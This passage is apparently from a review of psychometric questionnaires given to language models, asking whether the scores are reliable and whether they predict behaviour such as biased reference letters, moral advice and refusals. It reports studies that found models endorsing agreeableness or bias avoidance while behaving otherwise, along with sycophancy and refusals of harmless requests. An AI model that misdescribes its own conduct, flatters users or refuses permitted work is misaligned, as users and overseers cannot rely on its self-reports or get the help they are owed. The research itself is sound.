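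That leaves a lot unexplained. The directional bias that Meyer and colleagues found could account for some of it, since the main analysis doesn't compare forward-keyed with reverse-keyed items. For the VSM, the part about inner experience matters most for the questions on nervousness and happiness. Two models could differ on uncertainty avoidance just because one is more likely to answer that it feels tense.

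Models' answers can have a structure of their own. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used items about the behaviour of AI assistants and found five factors, including verbosity and guardedness. The factors were nearly the same in separate halves of the data, and none was reliably related to the Big Five. But when direct statements and short scenarios covered the same dimensions, the two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders.

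### The case for valid measurement

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires and 11 tests of related qualities. To create variation, they simulated 1,250 respondents per model by combining 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", with five introductions and five versions of the answer scale.

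Models without instruction training did badly, while larger models with it did well. For GPT-4o and Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90. Many relationships with other tests also matched those found in people. For example, higher extraversion went with more positive emotions, and higher agreeableness went with less aggression.

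A habit of agreeing can't explain these results. The longer questionnaire was a 300-item Big Five inventory of the kind Meyer and colleagues used, in which agreeing raises the trait score on roughly half the items and lowers it on the rest. Habit alone would have produced alphas around or below zero, but the 62-billion-parameter version of Flan-PaLM had reliabilities in the mid to high 0.90s, so its answers must have followed the meaning of the items.

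The two studies are compatible because Meyer and colleagues compared the default answers of different models, while Serapio-García and colleagues compared one model's answers under different persona descriptions. A model can play a talkative person consistently without being more talkative by default than other models.

Jung and colleagues point out that the results could still depend on the descriptions chosen. Balanced keying would also not remove a tendency to give flattering answers that is stronger under some prompts than others, and this tendency would make supposedly separate traits rise and fall together. Serapio-García and colleagues checked for such overlap by requiring correlations between matching traits to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o passed with 0.48, but GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 0.28 despite its excellent reliability.

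A model could also learn from text about people which traits go together. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) examined the internal representations of Qwen 2.5 7B and found that traits were related there in much the same way as in human judgements of personality. The study suggests that this structure is present in language itself. If so, consistent answers from a persona mainly show that the model has learned how people describe one another.

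Even then, the imitation is imperfect. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's follow-up, the typical text-writing model scored 0.82 on an index of similarity to the human factors, while the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.97. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) built the human correlations between traits into its simulated respondents. On 20 held-out questions, these respondents scored 0.85 to 0.87, while two halves of a human sample matched each other at 0.99.

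## Do the scores predict what a model does?

A company choosing a chatbot for its staff might want to know whether the chatbot tells people to defer to their managers. The company could read several hundred of the chatbot's replies, or save a lot of time by asking it the VSM's four power distance questions. The questions can replace the reading only if models with higher scores are also more likely to advise deference.

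To check whether the scores predict behavior, researchers give models a questionnaire and a task that should reveal the same quality, then correlate the results. They can compare different models, different personas played by one model, or runs of one model under slightly different settings.

### Sexism, racism and moral advice

Jung and colleagues compared 17 models on questionnaires about sexism, racism and five moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. They first checked reliability. When they reworded the items, most models kept their answers about as often as 144 people did. Changing a colon to a question mark also made little difference, but reversing the answer options did. After the reversal, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Gemma 3 1B kept none on the racism questionnaire.

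The models' scores correlated with each other much as people's scores do. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), and those that put more weight on fairness tended to score lower on hostility to women (−0.37). Taken alone, these correlations might suggest that the questionnaires work.

Jung and colleagues then gave the models three tasks.

| Questionnaire | Task | Measure of behaviour |
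|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Write 48 reference letters, half for a woman and half for a man | How far stereotyped words differ between the two sets of letters |
| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to users who differ only in race | How much better off the neighbourhoods suggested to white users are |
| Moral foundations | Advise on 227 dilemmas | Share of advice that upholds each foundation |

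One model couldn't follow the task instructions, which left 16. For sexism and racism, questionnaire scores correlated negatively with behaviour, and the correlations ranged from weak to strong. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters of any model. For the moral foundations, the correlations were negative or weakly positive.

With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the weak ones could be due to chance. Two of the tasks also have problems. The printed list of "communal" words, meant to be stereotypically female, includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Because "her" is the feminine form of both "him" and "his", a letter about a woman would count as more communal than an otherwise identical letter about a man. If the researchers used the list as printed, the sexism measure partly reflects how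 often a model uses pronouns.

The racism result may be partly due to model size. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap between the neighbourhoods suggested to white and Black users grew with every increase in size, from 0.86 to 3.21 on the study's index. Small models may be unable to identify poor neighbourhoods. Larger models within a family also tended to have lower racism scores, so size alone could produce a negative correlation between the score and the gap. Even so, someone who used the questionnaire to choose the least biased model would tend to choose a more biased one.

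Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. That seems plausible, and it would explain why the questionnaires' results are consistent with each other but not with behaviour.

### A questionnaire about chatbot behaviour

Another explanation for failed predictions is that the questionnaires measure the wrong things. Psychologists developed the concepts of hostile sexism and extraversion to describe differences between people, and models may differ in other ways. If so, a questionnaire about qualities that models do have might predict their behavior better.

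In June 2026, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tested whether a model's scores predict its behavior. Its 240 statements concern habits that researchers have documented in chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily and adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of the 25 models rated every statement 30 times. Factor analysis reduced the set to 100 statements in five groups. All five had excellent internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

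The models also answered 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. Three judge models rated all 2,500 replies on the same five qualities, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

| Quality | What a high score means | Self-report and human ratings | Human and judge ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
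| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | Is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | Is original and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

The correlations between self-report and human ratings averaged 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Unreliable ratings can't explain a figure this low. If the questionnaire has almost no noise, its correlation with the ratings can reach roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability at most. The guardedness ratings had a reliability of 0.62, which allows a correlation of up to about 0.79, but the observed correlation was slightly negative. Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire answers placed it a little below average in guardedness, while human raters found it far more guarded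 than average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 71 per cent of the highest possible value, which is √0.31, or 0.56. But the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

The study concludes that self-reports on the other four qualities predicted neither human perceptions nor objective measures. There is little evidence for the claim about objective measures. The study matched its counts of words and formatting only to verbosity, responsiveness and guardedness, so deference and boldness had no matching count. The count for guardedness, which looked for refusal phrases, disagreed with the human ratings and was set aside.

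Still, concepts borrowed from human tests cannot explain this result. The statements described chatbot habits, and the raters looked for the same habits in the replies. For most of these habits, people and judge models broadly agreed on which models had them, yet the self-reports did not predict the ratings. The format could explain this, since a model may respond to a rating scale differently from a user's question, but that problem applies to every questionnaire of this kind, including the VSM and the DIT.

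Judge models' ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the tested models' self-reports, while human ratings correlated at only 0.18. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) before any correction for testing several qualities, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a researcher who checks a questionnaire only against judge models could wrongly conclude that it works.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, matched questions and behaviour more closely. They took statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them as recommendations. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that people who are upset at someone try to put themselves in that person's shoes. For each of 155 such statements,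 they generated up to 16 situations in which a user has to choose between following the recommendation and going against it.

The ratings of 25 models poorly predicted their advice in these situations. Models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. A sensible adviser might do that occasionally, because a good general rule has exceptions and every situation was meant to be a real dilemma. But the ratings don't indicate how often a model makes exceptions, so they are not much use for predicting its advice.

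### Two results behind a review

In their review of value tests for models, Didenko and colleagues also cite a median correlation of 0.04 between a values questionnaire and free-text answers, and correlations below 0.3 between values and donations. Both figures are correct, but the full results in the original papers are less bleak.

The first comes from *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), which used the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The questionnaire describes 40 people and asks how similar the respondent is to each. It measures psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, achievement and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). The models also responded to 5,144 situations in three ways: rating suggested responses one at a time, choosing between two responses, and writing their own answers. Software then identified the values in the responses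 and answers.

For each model, Chetvergov and colleagues ranked the ten values under each method and correlated the rankings. The figures therefore show how closely the methods agree for a given model and do not compare one model with another.

| Rankings compared | Median correlation | Number of model versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices, same situations | 0.73 | 17 |
| Choices and free answers, same situations | 0.50 | 23 |
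| Ratings and free answers, same situations | 0.44 | 18 |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 | 14 |

The 14 correlations behind the last figure ranged from −0.18 to 0.46. Chetvergov and colleagues say the low median is to be expected because the questionnaire and the situations share no items and use different formats. The situations also limit which values can appear. Universalism ranked second on the questionnaire but ninth in the free answers. The software found it in fewer than 5 per cent of those answers, nearly always in a favourable sense, so the models may have had few occasions to mention it. The software is another source of error, since it found no value in almost half of the answers.

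Ratings predicted choices much better when the model chose between the same responses it had rated. The ten model versions that passed all of the study's checks chose the response they had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. That is well above chance, but picking one of two printed options is still closer to answering a questionnaire than to ordinary use.

The donation result comes from *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), in which models took on the personas of 60 characters from J.R.R. Tolkien's fiction, such as Gandalf. They filled in the same values questionnaire after a short chat on an unrelated topic. In a separate task, the characters decided how many of ten coins to give to a beggar. Kovač and colleagues expected characters who valued benevolence and universalism to give more, and those who valued power and achievement to give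 less.

In the most stable models the correlations had the expected signs, but none was high. The one the study highlights, for benevolence in Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, was below 0.3. However, neither the value scores nor the donations were very stable. When the topic of the chat changed, that model's value scores had an average correlation of 0.43 with the earlier ones, and its donations had 0.31. If these figures are treated as reliabilities, the highest possible correlation between values and donations is about √(0.43 × 0.31), or 0.37. This limit is rough because the study compared values and donations after chats on the same topic. It suggests that the low correlation was due more to the model's failure to keep its characters distinct than to the lack of any link between their values and their actions.

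### Do people do any better?

People's scores on broad personality traits are also a poor guide to specific behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, note that correlations between the two rarely exceed 0.20, compared with about 0.47 for questions about a person's intention to do a particular thing. *The Personality Illusion* had found that models' self-reported traits predicted their behaviour at close to chance level, and in the 2026 paper several of the same researchers asked whether broad traits had been the wrong thing to measure.

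Researchers gave 11 models both Big Five questions and more specific questions, followed by tasks on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. They calculated each correlation across about 54 runs of one model under different settings. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, which is within the human range. The best Big Five traits had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07.

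This is the most encouraging result for self-report, but it has a serious weakness, because a model can see its earlier answers in the same conversation and act consistently with them. Kocielnik and colleagues also found that models tend to adopt a policy just because someone has asked them to evaluate it. When they put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the link disappeared for most models, most sharply for sycophancy. It remained for implicit bias, but the correlation was negative (−0.59 in the shared conversation), meaning that models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted this from research on people, but a user who believed the answers would be misled.

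The correlations also differed greatly between models. In the shared conversation, they averaged 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a questionnaire that works on one model may not work on another from the same family.

The comparison with people is partly fair. It is a good reason not to expect a correlation of 0.8 and to prefer specific questions, but it doesn't explain the negative correlations that Jung and colleagues found. It also applies less well to the 25-model study, which averaged ratings over many replies. Averaging should make behaviour easier to predict, because random variation between replies partly cancels out.

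A better defence of the scores is that the samples are small. A study needs about 50 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40, and about 190 to detect one of 0.20, which is typical of human traits. Models from one developer also share training data and methods, so 25 models provide less information than 25 unrelated respondents would. In the 25-model study, leaving out any one developer didn't change the conclusions, but the confidence intervals for single qualities were wide (−0.33 to 0.47 for boldness). The study is good evidence against a strong general link between self-report and behaviour, but it can't rule out a modest link for any one quality.

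Some researchers may not need a prediction, because what a model says is sometimes the behaviour they want to study. People ask chatbots, for example, whether to contradict a boss or what matters in a job. A questionnaire could reasonably measure what a model says about values, but users rarely ask for a number from 1 to 5, so researchers would still need to show that models say similar things in conversation.

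### How to test the VSM and the DIT

None of the VSM and DIT studies described so far compares the scores with behaviour in a separate task, and such a study may not exist yet. The closest is probably the one that found a correlation between chatbots' DIT scores and their scores on a second test of moral reasoning, but that test is also a questionnaire.

A researcher could test whether VSM scores predict behaviour by starting with existing scores. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown had eight models answer the questionnaire as a person from each of six countries and with no country named, and collected 50 questionnaires for each of the 56 combinations of model and prompt. The researcher could give the same models work problems under the same country conditions. For power distance, an employee might ask for help with an email about a manager's mistake, or a manager might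 ask how to decide on a new shift pattern. Human raters who don't know the scores would judge how far each reply favours deference to authority. For other dimensions, the tasks could include Khan and colleagues' cover letters and the debate statements in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*.

The constant C would not affect the correlation. But the 56 combinations are not independent respondents, so the researcher should calculate a correlation across the six countries for each model and then average the eight results. Even a high average would show only that the personas are consistent, perhaps because the same stereotype of a country shapes both the answers and the emails. To find out whether default scores predict default behaviour, the researcher would need to test about 50 models without personas.

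The DIT needs a different kind of task, because its score ignores the respondent's decision. One could write pairs of dilemmas that differ only in who benefits. In one version, the user asks whether to report a colleague's error that cost the user a bonus. In the other, the user made the error and asks whether to admit it. A model that follows principle should give the same advice in both, while one that gives weight to personal interest should favor whatever suits the user. If the P-score measures what it is supposed to, models with higher scores should change their advice between versions less often.

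The researcher should give the questionnaire and the dilemmas in separate conversations, and use new dilemmas that avoid the wording of the DIT's items. They should also check whether the P-score predicts the model's advice any better than a general knowledge exam does, since more capable models may simply do well on both.
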